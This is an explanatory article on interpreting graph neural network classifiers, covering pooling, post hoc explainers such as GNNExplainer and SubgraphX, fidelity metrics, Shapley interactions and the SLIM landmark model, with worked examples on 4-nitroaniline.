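# Interpretability of graph classifiers: do explicit parts and connections make decisions easier to explain?

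## What does it mean to explain a graph classifier's decision?

A graph is a set of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph classifier assigns one label to a whole graph, such as "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic" for a molecule. Most graph classifiers today are graph neural networks, which compute directly on nodes and edges. Like other deep networks, they output a label without an explanation, and interpretability research tries to find out what in the graph and in the model's computation led to that label.

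The molecule 4-nitroaniline is a convenient example. It has a ring of six carbon atoms, with a nitro group (NO₂) on one side and an amino group (NH₂) on the opposite side. Without its hydrogens, which many chemical datasets omit, it is a graph of ten nodes and ten edges. Each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Three numbers are enough here, with carbon as (1, 0, 0), nitrogen as (0, 1, 0) and oxygen as (0, 0, 1). The ring, the nitro group and the amino group are *parts* of the graph, meaning pieces that a chemist would recognise as units. Without its hydrogens, the amino group is a single node.

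### From a molecule to a label

The usual model works in three steps. The name of the first, message passing, comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight earlier models shared one scheme: each node repeatedly updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. A widely used version is the Graph Isomorphism Network, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*:

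$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\epsilon$ adjusts the weight of the node's own vector, and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. If we set $\epsilon$ to zero and skip the MLP, we can work through one round by hand. The nitrogen of the nitro group has one carbon and two oxygens as neighbours, so its vector goes from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2). The amino nitrogen has only a carbon next to it, so its vector becomes (1, 1, 0). The two nitrogens started with the same vector and now differ because their neighbours differ. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within $k$ edges of it.

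Pooling, or readout, then combines all node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. The simplest form is a sum over the nodes after the last round, $K$:

$$h_G = \sum_{v \in G} h_v^{(K)}$$

The result must not depend on the order of the nodes, because a molecule's atoms have no natural order. In the hand calculation, the ten vectors sum to (20, 6, 4), and no entry corresponds to the nitro group or the ring. This causes much of the difficulty in explaining a decision.

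Finally a classifier $g$, usually another small network, turns the pooled vector into a probability for each label:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(h_G)\big)$$

### What an explanation can be about

Someone who asks why a model classified a molecule as mutagenic may want a score for each atom. They may also want to know how important a part of the molecule is as a unit, which atom scores do not settle. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a model as complex as a graph neural network, the importance of nodes and edges does not convert directly into the importance of the subgraph they form. A chemist might also ask about the connection between parts, such as whether the label would change if a ring and a nitro group were both present but the bond between them were missing, or if the nitro group were elsewhere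 on the ring.

These questions are all about a single molecule. We can also ask what the model treats as typical of mutagenic molecules in general. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), calls the two kinds of question instance-level and model-level. XGNN, for example, is a model-level method that uses reinforcement learning to generate one representative graph for each class, according to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026). The 2020 survey warns that such a graph may not correspond to anything in the real world.

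An explanation of the decision on a single graph usually consists of the nodes and edges it presents as responsible for the label, called an explanation subgraph. In a molecule, this suits questions about atoms and parts but is less informative about connections. The bond between a ring and a nitro group, for example, may appear in the subgraph only because the atoms at both ends do.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

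*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language models, distinguishes two standards that also appear in the work on graphs. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier has only learned to count nitrogen atoms, because the mutagenic molecules in its training data happened to have more of them. An explanation that highlights a molecule's nitro group would satisfy a chemist, who knows that nitro groups can cause mutations, but it would misrepresent how the model reached its decision. A faithful explanation would highlight the molecule's two nitrogen atoms, even though that would look odd. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction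 of reoffending along with a persuasive explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, at least on artificial data. Researchers plant a pattern that determines the label and check whether the explanation picks it out. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve explanation methods on eight types of model and scored plausibility by AUROC. This is roughly the chance that a node from the planted pattern receives a higher score than a node from outside it, so random guessing would get 0.5. A low AUROC may mean that the explanation is poor,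 or that the model learned something other than the planted pattern. To make the second possibility less likely, Longa and colleagues kept only models with at least 95% training accuracy, though a model can still reach that accuracy without relying on the planted pattern.

*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) evaluates faithfulness and plausibility separately. Its model, AMIGA, computes its score as a sum of contributions, so the reported contributions reproduce the score exactly, which the paper counts as faithfulness. The paper measures plausibility on two synthetic datasets, where AMIGA reached AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. Two other interpretable models reached only 0.45 and 0.54 on the second dataset, so an interpretable design does not guarantee that the explanation will recover the expected pattern. Outside synthetic data, a known correct explanation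 is rarely available for comparison, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls the deepest difficulty in the area.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation is the work of a separate method that someone applies to a finished model. A self-explainable model produces its explanation as a step in making the prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, write the common design as

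$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

where an extractor $e$ selects a subgraph and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from it. The appeal is easy to see: if $g$ receives only the nitro group, the label would seem to rest on the nitro group. But Jacovi and Goldberg hold that "inherent interpretability" is a claim like any other, and that built-in explanations must pass the same tests as post hoc ones. The caution was justified, since Azzolin and colleagues found self-explainable models whose explanations had nothing to do with how they inferred the label.

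### Two standard post hoc methods

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, learns a mask over the edges of the graph. It looks for the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$, defined as $H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$, where $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained model, so the task reduces to finding a subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible. Because there are too many subgraphs to try them all, the method gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the original label as probable as possible. One penalty keeps the total weight small, another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and a threshold at the end removes the weak edges. A similar mask selects node features. On a set of 4,337 molecules with mutagenicity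 labels, the method highlighted carbon rings, NH₂ and NO₂. Ying and colleagues call this correct because chemists know these groups to be mutagenic, so the result is evidence of plausibility. One drawback of the mask is that an edge with weight 0.4 exists in no real molecule and may itself affect the output, a problem that the survey by Yuan and colleagues calls "introduced evidence". Another is that, for graph classification, the remaining edges may not form one connected piece, so Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest piece where the user expects a chemical group.

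SubgraphX, the method of the 2021 paper by Yuan and colleagues, searches through connected subgraphs instead. It starts from the whole graph and prunes it node by node, using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that tries many sequences of removals and concentrates on those that have scored well so far. When the subgraphs are small enough, the best-scoring one becomes the explanation. The score is an estimate of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player, and every other node within reach of it by message passing counts as a player too. The method draws $T$ random sets $S_t$ of these other nodes and averages what the subgraph adds to the model's output $f$:

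$$\phi(G_i) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S_t)\big]$$

To leave a node out, SubgraphX sets its features to zero but keeps the node and its edges in place, because graph networks are sensitive to changes in structure. The model therefore still receives the structure of the part left out. The search is also slow, taking 77.8 seconds per molecule on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, compared with 16.2 seconds for GNNExplainer.

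### Fidelity and sparsity

To compare such methods without a known correct explanation, researchers change the graph and watch the output. The survey by Yuan and colleagues gives the standard definitions. Let $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ be the probability that the model gives to its own predicted label $y_i$ for graph $i$. Let $G_i^{m_i}$ be the graph with only the explanation kept, and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ the graph with the explanation removed. Over $N$ graphs,

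$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\big]$$

A good explanation has high Fidelity+, because removing the parts that mattered should lower the probability, and low Fidelity−, because keeping only those parts should preserve it. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out, also averaged over graphs. Measuring it guards against the trivial explanation that consists of the whole graph.

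Suppose the model gives 4-nitroaniline a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic. The table shows how to calculate the scores for three possible explanations, using invented model outputs.

| Explanation | Atoms | Output without it | Output with it alone | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Amino group | 1 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
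| Carbon ring | 6 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The nitro group is clearly the best of the three. A coarser version of both measures counts changes in the predicted label instead of changes in probability. On that version, the nitro group scores a perfect 1 on Fidelity+, because removing it drops the output below one half, and a perfect 0 on Fidelity−.

The two measures correspond to necessity and sufficiency. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) treats an explanation as faithful when it contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction, and combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) applies the same two measures to explanations of a whole class and reports the gap between the two scores.

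Fidelity scores mean little without a baseline. At a sparsity of 0.7 on BBBP, a set of molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, the survey by Yuan and colleagues reports a Fidelity+ of 0.45 for SubgraphX, 0.11 for GNNExplainer and 0.12 for random importance scores. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset, random scores reached 0.49, so removing almost any part of those graphs disrupts the model's predictions. Fidelity+ therefore partly measures damage to the graph, which is one of several known weaknesses of these tests.

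### Two meanings of "interaction"

Papers on graph classifiers use the word "interaction" in two senses. It can mean a connection between parts of the input, such as the edges that join a nitro group to a ring. It can also mean an interaction effect in the model, which occurs when two parts together change the model's output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use the word for the effect. For two nodes $i$ and $j$, and a set $T$ of other nodes already present, they compute a quantity equal to

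$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = \nu(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu(T)$$

where $\nu$ is the model's output when it receives the features of only the listed nodes. A positive value indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. The same arithmetic works for whole parts. Let the invented model give 0.20 when every part is masked and 0.85 for the ring and nitro group together. From the masked state the ring alone adds 0.05 and the nitro group alone adds 0.60. Together they add 0.65, exactly the sum, so there is no interaction effect even though a bond joins the two.

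Two parts of a graph can also interact in a model's decision when the rule it has learned doesn't require an edge between them. In Grid-House, a synthetic dataset by Longa and colleagues, every graph has a random base with a small grid, a small house shape, or both attached, and the label is positive only if both are present. A model that has learned this rule perfectly outputs 0 for either shape alone and 1 for the pair, so the interaction effect is 1 whether or not an edge joins the grid and the house.

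A single importance score per part cannot show this. The Shapley value would give the grid and the house 0.5 each, the same as if each had contributed 0.5 on its own. Yuan and colleagues write in the SubgraphX paper that Shapley values capture "interactions among different graph structures". Joint effects do count toward each score, but the score does not separate them from individual effects. Muschalik and colleagues make this objection to Shapley values in general.

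The ambiguity matters for a proposal by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who introduced a classifier named SLIM in *Structural Landmarking and Interaction Modelling*. They argue that the properties of a complex system arise largely from the interaction among its components, and that pooling mixes the components together. They therefore expect a model that represents the parts of a graph and their interactions explicitly to be more interpretable and more accurate. But SLIM's "interaction matrix" is a table of how strongly each type of part is connected to each other type, and Zhang and colleagues describe its entries as "geometric connections". The matrix describes the molecule, and it is not enough on its own to determine whether the classifier relied on a given entry or whether two parts had a joint effect on the label. Supporting the claim that explicit parts and connections make decisions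 easier to explain therefore requires evidence that the resulting explanations are faithful and that people understand the model better with them.

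## What does pooling hide?

The case for classifiers built on parts begins with a criticism of pooling, which combines a graph's node vectors into one. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that after pooling, the classifier can no longer identify substructures or interactions between them, a problem they call "vanishing spatial resolution". They also argued that it is hard to analyse how much of the information from message passing reaches the prediction.

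Jeon and Park (2025) make a similar criticism in *GDLNN*, where they argue for a classifier that describes each graph by a list of readable patterns. They call the pooled vector a "complex mixture" of node and edge features, and argue that standard explanation techniques, which pick out the important entries of a vector, cannot be applied to graph neural networks. One could run such a technique on a pooled vector, but knowing that entry 17 mattered is little use to someone who doesn't know what entry 17 stands for.

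In the 2022 version of the SLIM paper, Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They "speculate" that pooling harms interpretability and concede that it can still give different graphs different vectors, but object that tracing a decision back to meaningful parts takes "nontrivial effort". Their claim that the information is hard to reach is easier to defend than the 2020 paper's claim, which is mostly that the information is gone.

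This criticism applies to models that people still build. Plain sum or mean pooling remains hard to beat on many benchmarks, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 more elaborate pooling methods on 28 datasets. None was consistently best, and models without them did about as well as most models that used them.

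### When a score splits exactly

Take a graph with three nodes, A, B and C, whose vectors after message passing are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Sum pooling gives (2, 3). A linear classifier with weights (1, −1) computes 2 − 3 = −1. Because the classifier is linear, it makes no difference whether the model adds the vectors first or applies the weights first:

$$w \cdot h_G = w \cdot \sum_{v} h_v = \sum_{v} w \cdot h_v$$

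Node A therefore contributes 1, B contributes −2 and C contributes 0. These contributions add up exactly to the score and require no estimation. If the classifier has a constant term, that term belongs to no node. The split applies to the score before the softmax, since probabilities do not add up this way.

Now suppose that the score is the product of the two pooled entries, 2 × 3 = 6. Writing each entry as a sum over A, B and C and multiplying out gives

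$$(1+0+1)(0+2+1) = \underbrace{1}_{C} + \underbrace{2}_{A,B} + \underbrace{1}_{A,C} + \underbrace{2}_{B,C}$$

Only 1 of the 6 comes from a single node. The other 5 come from cross terms, which need two nodes at once, and the model contains no rule for dividing them. Several rules give a correct total:

| Rule for the terms of the product | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each of the two nodes | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
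| All to the node that supplies the first entry | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| All to the node that supplies the second entry | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Splitting each cross term equally between its two nodes gives the Shapley values, if an absent node counts as a vector of zeros. This split is reasonable, but it is based on a principle of fair division rather than on anything in the model. Removing one node at a time does not determine how to divide the cross terms either. The score drops by 3 without A, by 4 without B and by 4 without C. These drops add up to 11 because they count each cross term twice, once for each of its nodes.

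Real classifiers rarely multiply entries, but an ordinary hidden layer causes the same difficulty. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The sign of that input depends on all the nodes together, so the effect of one node depends on the others. For example, *hia-gat* (2026), which predicts the risk of traffic conflicts from graphs of vehicles, pools the vehicles' vectors and passes the result through a three-layer network with ReLU units.

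### Class activation mapping

The exact split is the basis of an established explanation method, class activation mapping. Its inventors designed it for image classifiers, and Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it to graphs. Their model averages the node vectors and applies a linear classifier and a softmax directly to the average. With $F_{k,n}$ for entry $k$ of node $n$'s final vector and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that entry for class $c$, the class score for a graph of $N$ nodes is

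$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F_{k,n}$$

and the heat map gives each node the value

$$L^c[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c F_{k,n}\Big)$$

The expression inside the ReLU is the node's contribution from the worked example, apart from the factor $1/N$. The ReLU sets negative contributions to zero. For the three nodes above, the map would show 1, 0, 0, even though B makes the score negative. Accounting for the full score requires leaving out the ReLU.

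The method also rules out networks with several fully connected layers between pooling and softmax, as Pope and colleagues note. A variant, Grad-CAM, lifts this restriction by replacing the weights with gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each entry changes. For the linear model, the two methods give the same map at the last layer. For the product score, the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2), so Grad-CAM would assign the three nodes values of 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 12, twice the actual score. These values measure the effect of small changes around the current input and no longer divide the score among the nodes.

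Pope and colleagues compared several methods on three sets of molecules, including BBBP. They hid every atom with a score above 0.01 and measured the loss of accuracy. A contrastive version of plain gradients caused the largest loss. Grad-CAM came second, even though its map has an exact relation to the classifier's score. One likely reason is that the map divides that score among the nodes' final vectors, and hiding an atom also changes its neighbours' vectors.

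### A node's score is not an atom's score

Message passing mixes information between atoms before pooling does. In the hand calculation for 4-nitroaniline, one round changed the vector of the nitro group's nitrogen from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2), where the last entry counts oxygen. The pooled vector is (20, 6, 4), so a linear classifier that used only the oxygen entry, with weight 1, would give a score of 4. Splitting that score exactly among the atoms assigns 2 to that nitrogen and 1 to each oxygen. The nitrogen gets half the credit, even though the score depends only on oxygen, because message passing added its neighbours' features to its vector.

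A second round spreads the credit further. The score becomes 12, of which each oxygen receives 3, the nitrogen 4, and the ring carbon next to it 2. A heat map would now show the ring as partly responsible. This simplified model skips the small network in each round, so every step is linear, and one could trace the sums back to the original atoms and return all the credit to the oxygens. Real models apply nonlinear functions between rounds, which also produce cross terms.

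*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, states that class activation mapping assumes the final node vectors reflect the input features that matter for the prediction. This assumption holds less well as the number of rounds of message passing grows. With three rounds, as in the model of Pope and colleagues, the nitrogen of the nitro group receives information from eight of the ten atoms in 4-nitroaniline. A high score on that nitrogen means that something about those eight atoms, as encoded in the nitrogen's final vector, raised the output.

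Avoiding pooling does not remove this problem. SLIM also uses the surroundings of each node as its parts, up to three edges away in the experiments, so neighbouring parts overlap heavily. However, a node vector can describe a part only because of this mixing. The vector (1, 1, 2) records a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens and a carbon, which nearly defines a nitro group attached to a carbon. Credit to such a vector is fairly easy to interpret as credit to the group, provided nobody mistakes it for credit to the nitrogen alone.

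### Lost information and unreadable information

The classifier can still identify some substructures after pooling, contrary to the strong claim of 2020 that it can no longer identify any. Suppose that after one round on 4-nitroaniline, the model subtracts 1 from each node's oxygen entry and replaces negative results with zero. The nitro group's nitrogen gets 1 and every other node gets 0. Sum pooling turns these values into a count of nitro groups, which the classifier can use, though it cannot tell where in the molecule the group is.

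Xu and colleagues proved more generally that if node features come from a countable set and graphs have bounded size, there is a function $f$ such that the sum of $f(x)$ over all nodes is different for every different collection of node vectors, counting repeats. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. For example, suppose only three kinds of node vector occur, none of them more than nine times. If a model converts them to 1, 10 and 100 before adding, a total of 213 can only mean three nodes of the first kind, one of the second and two of the third. The plain sum in the worked example can be the same for different collections, since (2, 0) and (0, 3) also add up to (2, 3).

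The theorem establishes that a suitable function exists, but training may not find it. For real-valued features, *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) cites a result that a node needs as many different aggregators as it has neighbours to combine their vectors injectively, and a single sum over a whole graph faces the same difficulty. Even an injective sum preserves only the node vectors. If message passing gives two different graphs the same collection of vectors, the difference is lost before pooling and pooling cannot recover it. This happens with a ring of six identical nodes and two separate rings of three, because in both graphs every node has exactly two neighbours that look like itself. Xu and colleagues showed that no model of this type can distinguish graphs that a classical procedure, the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, fails to distinguish.

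An injective encoding isn't necessarily readable. The total 213 is clear only to someone who knows the code. A trained model comes with no key to its code, which is spread over many numbers (512 in the last layer of Pope and colleagues' network). Together, those numbers may contain all the information about a nitro group even if no single one represents it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 2022 objection that tracing the classifier's behaviour back to parts takes effort.

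Keeping everything is not always desirable either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a good classifier has to treat different graphs with the same label alike. Xu and colleagues themselves used mean pooling for their social network datasets because it gave better test accuracy, even though it is not injective.

### What each kind of pooling lets one trace

The common kinds of pooling differ in what they can preserve, as Xu and colleagues showed for sum, mean and max. They also differ in how a score divides among nodes. The table shows the results of applying each kind to nodes A, B and C, followed by the linear classifier with weights (1, −1). The attention weights are invented.

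| Pooling | Pooled vector | What it can preserve | Score | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 3) | All node vectors, with repeats | −1 | A 1, B −2, C 0 |
| Mean | (0.67, 1) | Proportions of each kind of node | −0.33 | A 0.33, B −0.67, C 0 |
| Max | (1, 2) | Which kinds of node occur | −1 | A or C 1, B −2 |
| Attention (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.7, 1.1) | Weighted proportions | −0.4 | A 0.2, B −0.6, C 0 |

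Mean pooling, like sum pooling, splits the score into a separate contribution from each node, but each contribution depends on how many nodes the graph has. If a fourth node with the vector (0, 0) is added to the other three, A's contribution falls from 0.33 to 0.25 although nothing about A has changed.

Max pooling takes each entry from the node with the largest value, so one can trace each entry back to its node. Here A and C tie for the first entry. Removing either one leaves the score at −1, but removing both lowers it to −2. Someone who tests one node at a time would conclude that neither A nor C matters.

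Attention pooling is a weighted average with weights that the model computes itself. In the version that *hia-gat* uses, a small network gives each node a number, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1:

$$h_G = \sum_i \beta_i h_i$$

The weights alone do not explain a decision. Each weight is the share of a node's vector that enters the mixture, and it does not show what the classifier does with that vector. In the table, node C has the largest weight and contributes nothing, while B has a smaller weight and determines the sign of the score. *hia-gat* nevertheless describes the weights as a way for the model to focus on the most informative vehicles, and *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) describes a similar step in a toxicity model as emphasising the atoms and substructures most associated with toxicity.

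C still affects the score by reducing the weights of A and B. If C were absent and the other vectors stayed the same, the softmax would raise those weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the score would move from −0.4 to −0.8. Neither C's weight nor its contribution shows this effect.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from outside graph classification. In multiple instance learning, a model assigns one label to a bag of items, such as the patches of a large tissue image. The pooling step is the same, but there are no edges. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which introduced a trainable attention pooling, concluded that the weights give a reliable heat map. Later papers dispute this. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) reports objections that the weights are nonlinearly related to the prediction, do not separate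 evidence for a label from evidence against it, and ignore how patches contribute jointly. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) states that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), Sun, van Midden and colleagues hold that attention-based explanations do not faithfully capture how the model decides.

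Researchers who study attention more generally have had the same dispute. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) recounts that two 2019 papers found that large attention weights do not necessarily indicate high importance, and that a reply argued that attention can be faithful in certain cases. The 2022 paper adds that a faithful explanation must also get the direction of an effect right. Pooling weights cannot do this by themselves, because a softmax produces only positive numbers. They are best treated as one part of an explanation, since a node's contribution under a linear classifier is its pooling weight multiplied by its own score.

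### What a traceable readout costs

A model can keep a nonlinear classifier and an exact split if it applies the classifier to each item before adding. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* describes such an additive design, in which a network $\psi$ scores each weighted vector separately:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \psi(\beta_i h_i) \quad\text{instead of}\quad g\Big(\sum_i \beta_i h_i\Big)$$

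Each term is then the signed contribution of one item. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) goes further, with a design that lets one calculate exactly how the output changes when any patch of an X-ray is missing. If two patches show caries, removing one may correctly leave the output unchanged, because the tooth still has caries. A heat map locates the evidence without naming it, and *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* objects that additive models still present their result this way, which gives users limited insight.

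The drawback of these designs is that distant parts cannot have a joint effect on the score. Muschalik and colleagues proved that with linear pooling and a linear output layer, nodes can interact in the score only if some node lies within message-passing range of all of them. The two nitrogens of 4-nitroaniline are five edges apart, so after two rounds no atom has received information from both, and a linear readout simply adds their effects. Such a model could learn to require both of two distant parts, by setting a threshold that neither reaches alone, but it could not learn the rule "exactly one of the two", because if each part alone makes the score positive, both together make it even higher.

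How much this matters depends on the task. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-round model on the mutagenicity data, one with a linear readout and one with a two-layer network as the readout. The two versions had comparable accuracy, and the simpler explanations of both pointed to NO₂ groups. The nonlinear version also had joint effects between nodes outside each other's range, which the linear version cannot have. In their main experiments, a model with a linear readout reached 80.7% on this dataset, close to the 81.1% that Jeon and Park report for GDLNN, although the two teams trained and tested their models separately. On this dataset at least, a model with a readout that one can trace exactly seems to lose little accuracy.

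The criticism of pooling is therefore strongest for models like *hia-gat*, which put a nonlinear network after the pooling step. Even there, the cross terms come from the network, not from pooling. A model that replaces the pooled vector with a list of parts but keeps a nonlinear classifier will also have cross terms, though between parts that a person may be able to name. With a linear readout, pooling hides much less than Zhang and colleagues suggest, and most of the remaining obscurity comes from message passing. Their complaint about connections still stands, because the exact split has a term for each node but none for edges. A chemist therefore gets no number for the bond between the ring and the nitro group.

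## How does a model classify a graph by its parts and their connections?

A classifier can give a number for the bond between the ring and the nitro group only if its input has entries for connections. SLIM, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 and revised in a 2022 AAAI conference paper, sorts the surroundings of every node into a fixed number of types. It then predicts the label from the interaction matrix, a table of the connections between these types.

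The 2020 paper describes two "resolution dilemmas", the loss of detail in pooling and "exploding structural resolution". The second affects methods that match parts exactly, which treat two pieces that differ by a single atom as unrelated. The number of distinct pieces grows exponentially with their size, so these methods usually limit pieces to four or five nodes. A classifier with a separate feature for every piece also easily overfits, meaning that it learns chance patterns in its training data. SLIM instead groups similar pieces around learned points in vector space, called landmarks. All graphs share the same landmarks, so landmark 17 stands for the same type of part in every molecule.

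### From a node's surroundings to a landmark

A part in SLIM is a node together with everything up to $k$ edges away, so a graph with ten nodes has ten parts. The 2022 paper describes each part by counting the types of node at each distance from its centre:

$$Z = [\,X,\ \tilde{A}^{(1)}X,\ \tilde{A}^{(2)}X,\ \dots,\ \tilde{A}^{(k)}X\,]$$

Each row of $X$ gives the type of one node, and $\tilde{A}^{(d)}$ has a 1 for every pair of nodes exactly $d$ edges apart. The experiments used $k = 3$. For the two nitrogens of 4-nitroaniline, the counts of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen are:

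| Distance from the centre | Nitro nitrogen | Amino nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

The two descriptions differ only in the two oxygens. Nothing in this step is learned, and a person can read every number.

The counts leave out how the nodes are joined, so different structures can share one description. The middle carbon of a five-carbon chain has two carbons at distance 1 and two at distance 2, as does every carbon in a five-carbon ring. Three rounds of message passing can tell these two carbons apart, but the counts cannot. The counts can also distinguish some structures that message passing cannot, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two rings of three. Only nodes in the larger ring have other nodes at distances 2 and 3.

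A small network then converts each row of counts into a new vector:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}(ZT + B)$$

The model learns $T$ and $B$ during training. One of its training objectives rewards similar vectors for parts with adjacent centres. Writing $h_j$ for the vector of part $j$ and $N(j)$ for the neighbours of its centre, the model maximises, summed over all training graphs,

$$L_{\text{adjacent}} = \sum_j \sum_{l \in N(j)} \log \frac{\exp\langle h_j, h_l\rangle}{\sum_{l'} \exp\langle h_j, h_{l'}\rangle}$$

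Next, the model assigns each part to the $K$ landmarks $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. The assignment is soft: each part spreads a total weight of 1 over all landmarks, and nearer landmarks receive more. With the setting that Zhang and colleagues use, the weight of part $j$ for landmark $k$ is

$$W_{jk} = \frac{(1 + \lVert h_j - \mu_k\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k'} (1 + \lVert h_j - \mu_{k'}\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

If a part lies at squared distances of 1 and 9 from two landmarks, their weights are 0.83 and 0.17. With many landmarks, even the closest one can get little weight. If a part coincides with one landmark and lies at a squared distance of 9 from 99 others, the matching landmark gets only 9% of the weight.

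A clustering loss counteracts this. It compares $W$ with a sharpened version of itself:

$$\tilde{W}_{jk} = \frac{W_{jk}^2 / \sum_l W_{lk}}{\sum_{k'} W_{jk'}^2 / \sum_l W_{lk'}}, \qquad L_{\text{cluster}} = \mathrm{KL}(W, \tilde{W})$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Squaring favours large weights, so 0.83 and 0.17 become 0.96 and 0.04 if both landmarks have the same total weight in the graph. According to Zhang and colleagues, the loss also favours common patterns as landmarks, which matters because a rare pattern would probably be absent from new graphs.

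The full training loss adds the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \lambda_1 L_{\text{adjacent}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cluster}}$$

The landmarks therefore depend partly on the labels. The adjacency term also makes the landmarks harder to interpret. If nitro groups usually sit on rings, the term pulls the vectors of nitro and ring parts together, but a table of connections is only useful if the two have different landmarks. The strength of this effect depends on $\lambda_1$, which was 0.01 in 2020 and was selected from values between 0.01 and 100 in the 2022 experiments.

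### The interaction matrix

Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge. The interaction matrix is

$$C = W^{\top} A W, \qquad C_{kl} = \sum_{u,v} W_{uk}\, A_{uv}\, W_{vl}$$

The table of landmarks by landmarks is $W^{\top} A W$, because both papers define $W$ with one row per node and one column per landmark. Both print the product as $W A W^{\top}$, which doesn't match those dimensions. The table is $K \times K$ however many nodes the graph has. A separate vector, $p = W^{\top}\mathbf{1}$, gives the amount of each type of part in the graph, which the papers call the density.

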